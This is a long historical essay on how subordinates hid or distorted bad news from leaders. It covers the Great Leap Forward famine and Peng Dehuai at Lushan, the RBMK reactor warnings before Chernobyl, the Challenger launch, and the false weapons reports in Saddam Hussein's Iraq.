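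Most of the later steps are reasonable, but Qian assumed that a crop stores one-sixth of the year's sunlight, and a good crop in the field stores closer to 1%. With that figure, his method gives about 2,350 *jin*, or 17,600 kilograms per hectare, which is close to the best wheat yields on record. The calculation also leaves out water, soil and disease, so it could at most have set a ceiling, and it gave farmers no method for approaching one. Suiping's 3,500 *jin* nevertheless looked modest beside a ceiling of 39,000.

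Writers disagree about how much blame Qian deserves. The Huanqiu essay holds his article partly responsible for the failure of leaders, most of whom had grown up in villages, to doubt the records. P2P Foundation's *Qian Xuesen* treats the article as one of the ways he adapted to the political climate and so survived the purges. Qian probably did not start the exaggeration, since Suiping had already announced both of its records and his article took such yields as given. That does not excuse him for endorsing the yields, which few people in China could have questioned with more authority, even though he specialized in rockets and had no particular knowledge of crops.

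The subject has remained sensitive. In *历史研究遭遇政治规矩*, Hua and Wang compared Iris Chang's 1995 biography of Qian with the translation a Beijing publisher issued in 2011. They found more and more cuts and changes in the chapters on his life after 1950, and the last chapter was missing.

### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

In July 1959 the party leadership met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and a veteran of the revolution, had visited villages in his home province of Hunan the previous autumn, so he did not rely only on official reports. He wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised exaggerated reporting and the rush to extreme policies. Meng and colleagues describe him as the only high-level leader known to have raised the possibility of famine.

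Mao had the letter distributed to the meeting and attacked Peng as the head of an anti-party group. Peng lost his ministry that September. Some leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen or that more people were dying. They argued that even if this was true, the remedy was to enforce collective farming more strictly, so any bad news could count as a reason to continue the policy.

Mao knew by then that the 1958 harvest figure was too high. In August the leadership cut it from 375 million tons to 250 million, which was still a quarter more than farmers had grown. Admitting that subordinates had exaggerated was acceptable, but Peng had suggested that the policy itself was at fault.

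The state collected most of its grain in October and November, so Peng's warning came about three months before the most important decision, which was how much to take. Meng and colleagues think that if the other leaders had believed him, they could have taken less that autumn and saved lives.

The party instead began a new purge of "right opportunists". A county official who reported a shortage was now expressing the same opinion that had led Mao to dismiss a defence minister. *麦苗青菜花黄*, Dongfu's history of the famine in Sichuan province, describes officials across the country seizing farmers' last grain after the Lushan conference. In Sichuan, superiors punished anyone who reported poor harvests, excessive quotas or hunger. The provincial party secretary, Li Jingquan, had won Mao's favour by sending large amounts of grain to other provinces.

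Mass starvation followed in the winter and spring. The government did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, when it sent workers back to the villages and allowed families to grow and cook their own food again. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down 30 million tons of reserves and began importing more grain than it exported.

### Estimates of the death toll

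Most estimates of deaths between 1959 and 1961 lie between 16.5 million and 45 million. The demographer Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million in 1981, Judith Banister 30 million in 1987, and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million in 2010. A few estimates fall outside this range, as low as 3.5 million or as high as 55 million.

The disagreement over the death toll is partly about how many deaths went unregistered and partly about how many people would have died anyway. China had about 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand adds roughly two million famine deaths over three years. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward*, which defends Mao's record, disputes the high estimates and traces the figure of 16.5 million to official Chinese sources released after his death. Even that figure is nearly three times the toll of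 the Soviet famine of 1932–33.

### Ambition, fear and fixed quotas

Death rates varied enormously between provinces and counties, and economists have used the differences to test explanations. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) examines the ambitions of provincial leaders, some of whom were full members of the party's Central Committee and others alternate members, one rank lower. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley 2011) explains why rank mattered. The Politburo, the next rank up, had only about twenty seats, and veterans of the revolution held most of them, so a full member had little left to gain. An alternate member could realistically hope for promotion and had more reason to impress Mao.

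Kung and Chen's estimates of the link between political ambition and the famine are not safe to use. In a 2023 notice published under the article's own title, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, the American Political Science Review's editors warned that errors may make the core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung and Chen had found that provinces under alternate members took about 3% more excess grain and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They estimated that political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate, which would make ambition an important cause of the famine.

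Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a stronger design, comparing leaders just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. He again found that alternate members took more grain. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been close to that line. Li Jingquan's career also fits the theory poorly. He entered the Politburo in 1958, so full members evidently could still gain from pleasing Mao.

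He and Wu studied the effects of fear using local histories that recorded the number of Anti-Rightist victims in 1,389 counties. They compared how grain seizures and deaths changed after 1957 in counties with many victims and counties with few. An increase from 55 victims to 226 raised by 11 percentage points the chance that the state left a county less than 165 kilograms of grain per person. It also raised the average death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. Two earlier campaigns of repression, unrelated to grain policy, showed no such effect.

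A county with many "rightists" might have had a more zealous party secretary. He and Wu therefore repeated the test in counties that had changed secretaries between the purge and the Leap, and the effect remained. They also compared counties on either side of the front line in the civil war of the 1940s. Counties on the side that the communists captured later had more purge victims and, in 1960, more deaths. Their evidence linking the purge to lying is weaker. Heavily purged counties were somewhat more likely to announce record yields in *People's Daily*, but on one of the two measures this result only just passes a lenient statistical test. A frightened official could also take too much grain without inventing a record yield.

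Meng and colleagues argue that much of the famine would have happened even if officials had reported honestly. They calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural China still had 2,329 calories per person per day. They think 804 would have been enough to prevent mass deaths. County records from He and Wu suggest a lower figure, below 165 kilograms a year or about 1,600 calories a day, but that is still well above 804, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed. Across 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues found that places with better conditions for growing grain had higher death rates, but only during the famine.

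They explain this by noting that the government fixed each region's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from more productive regions. In their example, nobody misreports a harvest, and two regions each need 100 tons. The fertile one grows 250 tons in a normal year and the poorer one 170. Allowing for an occasional bad year, the government fixes quotas of 106 and 29 tons. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tons. The poorer region keeps 107 tons and survives, while the fertile region grows more food but keeps only 94 tons and goes hungry.

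To keep false harvest reports out of the analysis, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They conclude that fixed quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, and that differences in how zealously provinces carried out the Leap explain very little. These results probably understate the effect of lying, because comparing provinces cannot measure effects that false reports had on every province, for example by persuading the leadership that China had enough grain to export. Exaggerated harvest reports in earlier years would also have raised later quotas.

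Fixed quotas were partly a defence against lying. If a village's quota had depended on what its leaders reported, some would have under-reported to keep grain and others would have over-reported to win promotion. Fixed quotas removed both temptations, but they also meant that the state took the same amount of grain even when leaders truthfully reported a bad harvest. To adjust quotas without encouraging lies, the government needed harvest figures from people with nothing to gain or lose by them. State statisticians might have supplied such figures, but the purge of 1957 had sent many of them away for re-education.

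## Reactor safety warnings before Chernobyl

By the 1970s, a Soviet official who reported bad news might lose his job but seldom his life. The country had a collective leadership, whose members had removed Khrushchev in 1964 and could have removed his successors. Even so, when some specialists warned that a nuclear reactor was dangerous, most of their warnings went no further than ministries and design institutes. Specialists failed to get the reactor changed, and on 26 April 1986 it exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine.

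### Two flaws in the RBMK

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. Water flowed past uranium fuel in about 1,700 separate channels that ran through a stack of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium, and the water carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so if it boiled or leaked away, more neutrons survived and the chain reaction sped up, which boiled more water. Physicists call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. In most Western power reactors, the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

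The danger depends on the size of the effect. A small fraction of the neutrons, called β, emerges from the fuel only after a delay. While a reactor's excess reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons to grow, so power rises slowly enough to control. Above β, power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, gives the fullest account of the RBMK reactor's design. In it, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisers reassessed the accident and reprinted a Soviet commission's 1991 report. The reactor's designers had calculated that if the core lost its water, reactivity would rise by 2β and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations, the first of them in 1980, gave a rise of 5β and no shutdown.

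The other flaw was in the control rods. Operators lowered these neutron-absorbing rods into the core to weaken the reaction and raised them to strengthen it. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below each absorber to keep water out of the space the absorber left when it rose. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod came down, the graphite first pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so this lasted about three seconds for each rod.

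The shutdown flaw mattered little as long as enough neutron absorber was already inside the core. Operators measured this reserve as a number of control rods, and the rules required at least 15. According to calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown with a reserve of 30 rods would have weakened the reaction strongly. With 15 rods, it would have had little effect for six seconds, and with 7, it would have strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

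### The Leningrad accident of 1975

The first RBMK power station opened near Leningrad in 1973. Anatoly Aleksandrov, who headed the Kurchatov Institute and the project's scientific work, had said in 1972 that the state needed the station quickly to check his physicists' calculations. The result would inform an important decision about building more (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024, *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*). But the government had already approved the same type of reactor for Chernobyl in 1970.

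On the night of 30 November 1975, operators at Leningrad were taking one of unit 1's two turbines out of service. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, which was still running at full power, and the reactor shut down automatically. The staff had been operating with a reserve well below 15 rods before the accident itself, in which a fuel channel broke open and radioactive material escaped.

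The reactor belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive ministry that also made nuclear weapons. The official cause of the accident was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel, but a commission the ministry set up in 1976 recognised that the design was at fault. The Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system. RBMK stations got more highly enriched fuel and new automatic controls, which made the reactors steadier, but nobody installed the faster system until after Chernobyl.

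Chernobyl belonged to a different ministry, the Ministry of Energy, and its managers did not hear the real cause of the Leningrad accident. Yusov and colleagues mention a Chernobyl engineer, Vitaly Borets, who was training at Leningrad at the time but did not see the accident. Whatever he learned did not reach Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, who told the Politburo on 3 July 1986 that he and his colleagues had not known about the accident.

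Operators did receive a new rule after the accident, requiring them to shut the reactor down if the reserve fell below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer convicted over the Chernobyl disaster, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Soviet commission found the same explanation in the operating procedures, and Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he did not know why the limit existed.

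### Critics inside the Kurchatov Institute

Several scientists at the Kurchatov Institute had expressed concern about the RBMK, according to the historian David Marples, cited in Russian Life (2016). Valery Legasov, the institute's deputy director, said in his recorded memoirs, translated as *Tape 5 Side A* (2020), that Viktor Sidorenko, the head of the reactor department, had to leave because his colleagues did not understand him and the enthusiasts for rapid building had so much influence.

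Sidorenko became one of the leaders of the state committee for nuclear safety. The post looked promising for a critic, but the committee had grown out of a unit of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building and was weak. In 1986 he was still criticising the reactor, writing that even rebuilt RBMKs would not meet modern international standards.

V. P. Volkov, another physicist at the institute, is often described in accounts of the disaster as having foreseen it. The Soviet commission quoted a 1987 report in which he blamed the reactor's scientific managers for disregarding repeated signs of the void effect and concluded that an accident like Chernobyl had been inevitable. Because Volkov wrote this after the explosion, it is weaker evidence of a warning than a memorandum from before 1986 would be.

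The design institute's 1980 study is better evidence of what specialists knew. The institute's engineers found that reactivity responded more dangerously to steam as the rod reserve fell and the fuel aged. They also found that at low power the reaction could concentrate in one part of the core, reaching more than ten times the average strength. The institute used the study to plan further reactors at Chernobyl, but the people running the existing ones received no clear warning.

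### What the KGB reported

KGB officers did not depend on either ministry for their careers, so they could act as a somewhat independent check. In December 1978, Klockko, the head of the KGB's Chernobyl district office, told his superiors in Kiev that builders were breaking technical standards in ways that would lead to accidents (*Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*, 1978).

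About two months later, on 21 February 1979, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, passed the complaint to the party's Central Committee in a secret note, *Shortcomings in the Construction of the Chernobyl AEhS*. He wrote that departures from the design of unit 2 might lead to failures and accidents. Some foundation pillars were up to 150 millimetres out of line, gaps had formed in the concrete, and a deputy director had ordered workers to bury damaged waterproofing. Andropov added that 170 people had been injured at work in the first nine months of 1978.

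A modern introduction to the KGB (1979) note states that the Central Committee simply filed it. But papers published as *Construction Flaws* show that the energy minister, Pyotr Neporozhnyy, formed a special commission, and that his ministry ordered closer monitoring of building work at all nuclear stations. According to LB.ua (2026), the waterproofing complaint took a similar route, from a KGB agent at the station to Ukraine's party leader, who sent Neporozhnyy a coded telegram. In this case, bad news reached senior officials and they responded.

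The warning was about defects in the building, such as crooked pillars, which did not cause the explosion of unit 4. An informant could see bad concrete without knowing any reactor physics.

The KGB also reported equipment failures quickly. Unit 1 at Chernobyl made an emergency stop on 9 September 1982, and by the next day the KGB office in Kiev had informed its headquarters there and in Moscow (KGB, 1982). A fuel channel had ruptured and thrown fuel into the surrounding graphite. The station's staff knew about the rupture, but the Ministry of Energy's investigation was poor and did not establish the cause. The chief engineer lost his post and Bryukhanov received a reprimand. Four years later, Bryukhanov told the Politburo that the situation in 1982 had been essentially the same as in 1986.

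*From archives of VUChK GPU NKVD KGB* quotes a summary of design faults at Chernobyl that the Ukrainian KGB received in October 1984. The summary covered the danger from a broken main pipe, and the same archive papers record unreliable control equipment. Officials had repeatedly raised the equipment problem with the Energy Ministry's nuclear department and the institute that designed the station, without result. KGB officers eventually looked beyond problems with concrete, but they still had to rely on the responsible organisations to recognise and repair faults.

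### The rod measurements of 1983

Engineers detected the rod effect during start-up tests in November and December 1983, at the new Ignalina station in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's unit 4. In a letter of 23 December, the Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity. It added that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The institute proposed redesigning the rods, analysing how the reactor would behave in accidents and, in the meantime, limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

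On 2 February 1984 the chief designer's organisation wrote to other institutes and every RBMK station that it intended to limit fully withdrawn rods to 150, with the rest at least half a metre inside the core. This limit was insufficient because it still allowed a reserve of only three to five rods, well below the existing minimum of 15. Even this limit never entered the operating procedures, and the designers did not replace the rods.

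The stations had heard about a proposed restriction, but the operators did not know that their shutdown system could increase the reactor's power. According to the IAEA advisers, many specialists apparently believed that the conditions in which this effect mattered would never occur. In December 1984 an official council approved plans to bring existing RBMKs partly up to the safety standards of the time, but its experts overlooked some of the characteristics that later proved important.

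Those conditions did occur on the night of 25–26 April 1986. Staff were shutting down Unit 4 for maintenance and testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They had planned to run the test at a thermal output of at least 700 megawatts, but output fell to about 30 megawatts and they could raise it only to 200. Neutron-absorbing xenon had built up in the fuel, and the operators had withdrawn so many control rods that the reserve fell to six to eight. The computer that calculated the reserve was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each reading.

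An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds after the test began, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The IAEA's advisers think the control rods' effect was probably decisive, but caution that nobody may ever know for certain what started the power surge.

### Blame in Moscow and Vienna

Boris Shcherbina presented the government commission's findings to the Politburo on 3 July 1986. He named the operators' mistakes as the main cause, but he also explained both design flaws and called the RBMK potentially dangerous. Legasov told the meeting that the reactor's weak spot had been known for 15 years. Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister of medium machine building, insisted that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules.

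Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the party since 1985, accused Meshkov of shifting all the blame onto the station. In another record of the Politburo discussion (1986), he complained that scientists and ministers had assured the leaders for 30 years that everything was reliable. He blamed the staff for the accident and the reactor's physics for its scale.

The government acted on what it had learned about the design. Less than six weeks after the explosion, officials had announced that RBMK stations would keep all full-length rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and double the minimum reserve to 30. The news agency Tass gave the public a simpler explanation, blaming "gross breaches" of the rules by staff, according to the newspaper report *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, although the officials it named for punishment included Meshkov and a deputy director of the design institute.

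In August Legasov led a Soviet delegation to Vienna, where it told foreign experts that an extremely unlikely combination of violations had caused the disaster. The delegation disclosed the positive void coefficient but not the rod flaw. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and largely adopted it in their first report. Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the explosion from the Soviet figures, looked for another source of reactivity, and worked out that the rods could have supplied it. Soviet experts acknowledged this in 1987.

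Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, began a new investigation for the Soviet nuclear regulator in 1990. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him the reactor's recorded data. He found copies among the evidence from the criminal case, kept in a separate room at the Supreme Court because the papers were radioactive. He also said that the Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only the one involving the rods. The institute then prepared Legasov's report for Vienna.

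In INSAG-7 the IAEA advisers accepted much of what Steinberg's commission had found. Several of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. No document forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight main pumps, and normal procedures required staff to disable one of the automatic shutdown signals at low power. The advisers now put more weight on the reactor's design and on a weak "safety culture", meaning the commitment to safety among everyone involved, from designers to regulators. They still faulted the operators for letting the rod reserve fall too low and for improvising a new test plan while the reactor was in an unfamiliar state.

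As a former Chernobyl engineer, Steinberg might have wanted to defend the station's staff. But INSAG-7 contains a second Soviet report, signed by the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor, and Steinberg says its conclusions do not differ in principle from his.

### Secrecy, output and self-inspection

Nothing in these records suggests that specialists kept quiet for fear of Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party until 1982, or his successors. Critics could lose influence, as Sidorenko did at the Kurchatov Institute, though he moved to another senior post. The reactor's chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, even published a warning in a party journal about building so many nuclear stations near cities. A party official dismissed it in a memorandum as exaggerated, and the leaders of both ministries agreed that it was unfounded, which assured the leadership that it could ignore him.

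Secrecy largely accounts for the operators' ignorance. Officials had given a false cause for the Leningrad accident, and different ministries ran the two stations, so Bryukhanov had little chance of connecting that accident with the one at his own plant. But secrecy cannot explain why the designers, who had the measurements, left the rods unchanged for more than two years.

Production targets help explain the choice and design of Chernobyl's reactors. When the ministries chose a reactor for the plant in 1969, the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures of three options, but its equipment was the easiest to obtain. According to Steinberg, Soviet industry could not mass-produce the large steel vessels that a rival type needed, and the state wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. The designers accepted a high void coefficient because they wanted more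 energy from each load of fuel. They also designed the emergency system to reduce power gradually in most cases, to avoid disturbing the electricity grid.

Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, earned double pay for meeting the output quota, and his employees' pay also depended on production. Soviet nuclear stations had 1,042 emergency stops in the five years to 1985, 104 of them at Chernobyl. None led to a catastrophe, which made it easier to treat the next one as a repair job.

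The designers also had too much say over whether their own design was judged safe. The design institute and the Kurchatov Institute both approved the safety report for units 3 and 4, which listed no departures from the state's safety regulations, though Steinberg's commission later found many. The nuclear safety committee that accepted the report in 1975 was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor. Aleksandrov was both the RBMK's scientific head and president of the Academy of Sciences, so the country's highest scientific body was not well placed to review his work.

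An RBMK reactor could run for years without reaching the conditions that exposed its flaws, whereas Stalin's bomb designers had faced independent checks and a decisive test. Efim Slavsky, the minister of medium machine building, cited 30 years of operation as proof that the design was sound.

Self-interest and honest error are hard to separate here. Soviet computers were poor, and suitable three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident. The commission concluded that the designers knew about the reactor's dangerous properties but never calculated how bad the consequences could be. Short tenures, which can give officials a reason to stay silent about a rare hazard, are an unlikely explanation because Slavsky had held his post since 1957.

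A personalist ruler's ministries can have all the same problems, with fear of the ruler as another reason to stay silent. Removing him would not by itself give engineers an independent reviewer.

### The Challenger launch

Similar pressures existed in a democracy three months before Chernobyl. The US space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed after a freezing night, because cold made the seals stiff and slow to close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned his managers in July 1985 that a seal failure could destroy a shuttle.

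The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C). Managers at NASA, the US space agency, challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and approved the launch over their engineers' objections. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute.

Nobody involved in the Challenger launch feared prison, but NASA had an ambitious flight schedule and Thiokol wanted to keep its customer. As with the RBMK, earlier successes made a known defect look acceptable, and middle managers did not pass an objection up. The main difference came after the accident, when a presidential commission questioned Thiokol's engineers in public within weeks and published its findings in June 1986. Chernobyl's operators had to wait until 1992 for the IAEA's advisers to correct the account those advisers had accepted in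 Vienna.

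## Saddam Hussein's inner circle and weapons programmes

Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq from 1979 until an American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003. The invaders captured Saddam's files, recordings and many of his closest advisers, so historians can see more of his court than of almost any other modern dictator's. An Iraqi who told Saddam that a weapon would not work had reason to fear for his life, whereas a Soviet engineer who criticised the RBMK reactor in the 1980s risked his career. An Iraqi who said that the weapon would work might get a new car.

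### Prisoners, files and recordings

In 2003 the US military set up a team to find out how the war had looked from the Iraqi side. The team's report, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), draws on interviews with senior Iraqis, many of them prisoners, and on almost 700 files from a captured collection of about 600,000. It relies especially on General Raad Hamdani, who commanded a corps of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best-equipped troops, and talked to the team for more than 20 hours.

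The Duelfer report (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004) is named after Charles Duelfer, who led the search for Iraq's banned weapons as special advisor to the US director of central intelligence (DCI). Its account of how Saddam governed is the work of the Iraq Survey Group, the team of more than 1,200 people that carried out the search. One debriefer questioned Saddam over several months and offered him nothing in return. Duelfer thought Saddam talked to shape his place in history. Duelfer also warned that Saddam's top aides often did not know the truth, so investigators could not tell whether a wrong answer was a lie.

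Saddam also recorded his meetings and phone calls, and the invading forces captured thousands of hours of tape, according to the publisher of *The Saddam Tapes*. Nobody could reshape the recordings after the defeat, but a minister who agrees with Saddam on tape may have been hiding what he thought. The recordings that Woods, Palkki and colleagues examined for the Pentagon in *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* stop two years before the invasion, so evidence about the final months comes mainly from documents and interviews.

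### Relatives, spies and rival armies

In July 1979, as he took over the presidency, Saddam smoked cigars in front of Ba'ath Party leaders while his aides named 66 of them as plotters. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, he had all 66 executed, and one source says their replacements made up the firing squads. Tariq Aziz, Saddam's main foreign affairs adviser for many years, called this the cruelest thing he knew Saddam had done.

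Three years later, with a war against Iran going badly, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister, Riyad al-Ani, suggested that he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had him killed and sent the dismembered body to his wife. The other ministers then insisted unanimously that Saddam stay. This account comes from al-Ani's relative Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who therefore knew the danger of giving Saddam a frank answer when he ran Iraq's arms industry from 1997 to 2003.

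Saddam feared a coup or a revolt more than foreign conquest, and he had reason to. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, rebellions broke out in all but two provinces. He tried to prevent coups in large part by keeping his armed forces separate from one another. Besides the regular army, he had the Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard to protect him from both, and several militias. Neighbouring units could not discuss their defence plans, and he would not let his army have maps of Baghdad. At least five security organisations watched each senior commander. Hamdani said he made sure all the spies were in the room before he opened a staff meeting, so that none would miss it and report a secret gathering.

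Saddam readily chose loyalty over competence when appointing commanders. He put his son Qusay, who had briefly been at the front in 1984, in charge of the Republican Guard. He gave a cousin, Barzan Abd al-Ghafur, command of the Special Republican Guard, which would have to make the last stand in the capital. The defence minister explained after the 2003 war that Barzan was not clever enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join anyone else's plot. Barzan said that the appointment had made him feel sick, and he spent most of the war in hiding.

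### Saddam as his own analyst

In a recording from autumn 1990, shortly after invading Kuwait, Saddam told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from newspapers and political commentary. He wanted them to give him hard facts and leave the analysis, which he called "my specialty", to him. Saddam had never studied the United States closely and told an American interviewer that he relied on films to understand Western culture. Although a ruler who distrusts his analysts' motives has some reason to ask for raw information, Saddam's decision to analyse everything himself left nobody with the job of finding mistakes in his reasoning.

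Saddam's intelligence services might not have found much accurate information. In 2001 one of them wrongly warned him that "Pokémon", the name of a Japanese cartoon, meant "I am Jewish" in Hebrew. Few officials could use the internet, and most of those few avoided it because the secret police might charge them with disloyalty for opening the wrong page.

According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam knew his subordinates tended to lie. During the war with Iran he had checked what they told him by visiting army units and asking pointed questions. By 1998 he did this much less, largely because he feared assassination. Gunmen had badly wounded his elder son, Uday, in December 1996. Saddam said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, and his vice-president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, sometimes needed three days to reach him. He was also writing novels, and came to ministers' meetings without having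 read the summaries.

Saddam's advisers had to guess what he wanted. Tariq Aziz, who sat on a foreign policy committee with three other senior men, said the others usually argued for whatever they thought Saddam would prefer. This is close to the yes-man model. Saddam's personal secretary compared him to a computer, saying he made good decisions when his information was reliable and bad ones when it was not.

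### The Military Industrialization Commission

After Iraq invaded Kuwait, United Nations sanctions made it hard for the army to buy new equipment or spare parts. Saddam turned to the Military Industrialization Commission, the state body that ran the arms industry, for substitutes. Its annual report for 2002–03 listed more than 170 research projects, in fields including missiles, electronics, artillery and what it called strategic weapons.

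Some of this research may have existed only on paper. A senior official told American interviewers that the commission's leaders were too frightened of Saddam to refuse an order. When he asked for a weapon they knew Iraq could not develop, they said they could easily do it. When he asked about progress, they showed him faked plans and designs. Aziz put more emphasis on greed. He called the commission's people liars who claimed to be making or buying special weapons so that Saddam would give them money and cars, and he asked why none of the weapons worked.

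Both accounts have weaknesses. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis does not name the official, so nobody can judge how he knew. Aziz was a prisoner who had lost influence before the war, and he had reason to blame someone else for the defeat. Neither man estimated how many of the 170 projects were fakes.

The armed forces, which were supposed to receive the weapons, had similar complaints. A former commander of the Iraqi navy said that the commission had promised him boats and missiles. It built the missile launchers but lacked essential equipment to build the missiles, and he still had no boats when the war began in the project's third year. Hamdani wrote in his memoirs that the commission received large sums for secret weapons it would never deliver while the army could not get simple things.

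Huwaysh, who headed the commission, blamed outsiders. He said inventors and poorly paid professors took their ideas directly to Saddam, who rewarded them with cash and cars on flimsy evidence and then ordered the commission to pay for the work. In January 2000 a retired defence scientist won Saddam's support for a drone called Al Quds, over Huwaysh's objections. The project never got past two prototypes. Late in 2002 Saddam told the commission to give a young hacker anything he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a computer virus. Huwaysh was defending his own organisation when he told these stories, but he seems to have been right about the drone.

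Saddam liked it when people went around their superiors, because it let him check what the superiors told him. The Soviet leadership had similarly used a second team of physicists, Igor Tamm's group, to check another team's hydrogen bomb design, but the Iraqi scientists who reached Saddam were promoting their own designs. A professor who bypassed Huwaysh had as much reason to exaggerate as anyone at the commission, and Saddam could not judge the engineering himself.

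Having someone demonstrate the equipment would have been a better check. Late in 2000, Saddam heard that about seventy military vehicles could not move and told Qusay to deal with it. Republican Guard mechanics said they could repair the vehicles if they had the money, which Qusay provided. The man he sent to inspect the work found the vehicles freshly painted and apparently as good as new. For a second inspection, the staff had to find drivers to move them all to the other side of the vehicle park, but none would start.

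This inspection worked, but the result did not reach Saddam. Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles were running, and he ordered that nobody correct this. Like the governor in Putkaradze's model who has misreported one harvest, he could not tell the truth without admitting that his earlier report was false. The story comes from a single former official and may be wrong in its details. If it is broadly true, appointing relatives did not solve the problem, since even a favoured son hid a failure rather than report it.

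Iraqi scientists had sometimes produced working weapons despite their fear of Saddam. In the 1980s, they made chemical weapons, which his forces used against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. Saddam jailed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar and released him only when he agreed to work on a nuclear bomb, and Jafar went on to lead that programme. The Iraq Survey Group attributes the later growth of lying both to fear and to the sanctions, which left officials without the means to produce results. Frightened engineers had more reason to pretend once they lacked the money and parts to build what Saddam wanted.

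### Orders that officials did not believe

Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by 2003, although Western governments were convinced that it did. People often lied to Saddam about weapons, but the evidence suggests he knew Iraq had none. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" for gassing Kurdish civilians, recalled Saddam saying so at a meeting of his Revolutionary Command Council. But Saddam refused to remove all doubt in public, because Israel might then attack.

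Some of Saddam's senior officials knew less than he did, and for months after the war they thought a secret unit might still have a stockpile of weapons somewhere. One said that the American government's confidence had helped persuade him.

Saddam also had trouble persuading his subordinates that he had changed a policy. Late in 2002 he decided to let United Nations inspectors see what they wanted, so that President George W. Bush would have no excuse for war. The commission's staff had spent years hiding things from inspectors on his orders, and they were afraid to stop. Early in 2003, Ramadan had to speak for three hours at a mass meeting to convince them that the new policy was real. He said that factory managers had meanwhile kept obstructing the inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to.

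### Reviews of the 1991 war

American-led forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 in a ground campaign that lasted a few days. Saddam ordered a long series of reviews to learn from the war. His officers understood that they could not question the decision to invade Kuwait or conclude that Iraq had lost.

In one recorded session from about 1993, the commander of the Republican Guard praised his troops for spreading out so well that America's nuclear-tipped Pershing missiles were useless, though the United States had deployed none. He also said that the Guard had worked out when the attack would come, but did not mention that the American president had announced a deadline. His main proof of success was that the Guard had lost less than would be expected from such a heavy bombardment.

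Constant repetition turned these claims into doctrine. The army learned to disperse, dig in and hide, which is sensible under air attack but leaves units vulnerable to massed tanks, as the Republican Guard had found in 1991.

Hamdani says that he told the truth at a military conference on 23 December 1995. He argued that the Americans were growing stronger while Iraq grew weaker, and that Iraq should replace its heavy armoured units with light infantry trained for guerrilla war. Saddam replied that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead, and called him a mental hostage of American thinking. By Hamdani's account, the other speakers were frightened and changed their papers. The air force had been about to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training, but instead reported that it would be stronger.

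The Joint Center for Operational Analysis suspects that Saddam's anger was partly an act. He had been ordering studies of how other countries fought the Americans, and a captured letter from November 1995 concerns a Vietnamese general's secret visit to exchange experiences. Saddam evidently wanted to know how to fight a stronger enemy, but he would not let an officer say in front of the others that Iraq had been beaten. Mao had made a similar distinction at Lushan, when he accepted that the harvest figures were inflated but dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticising the policy.

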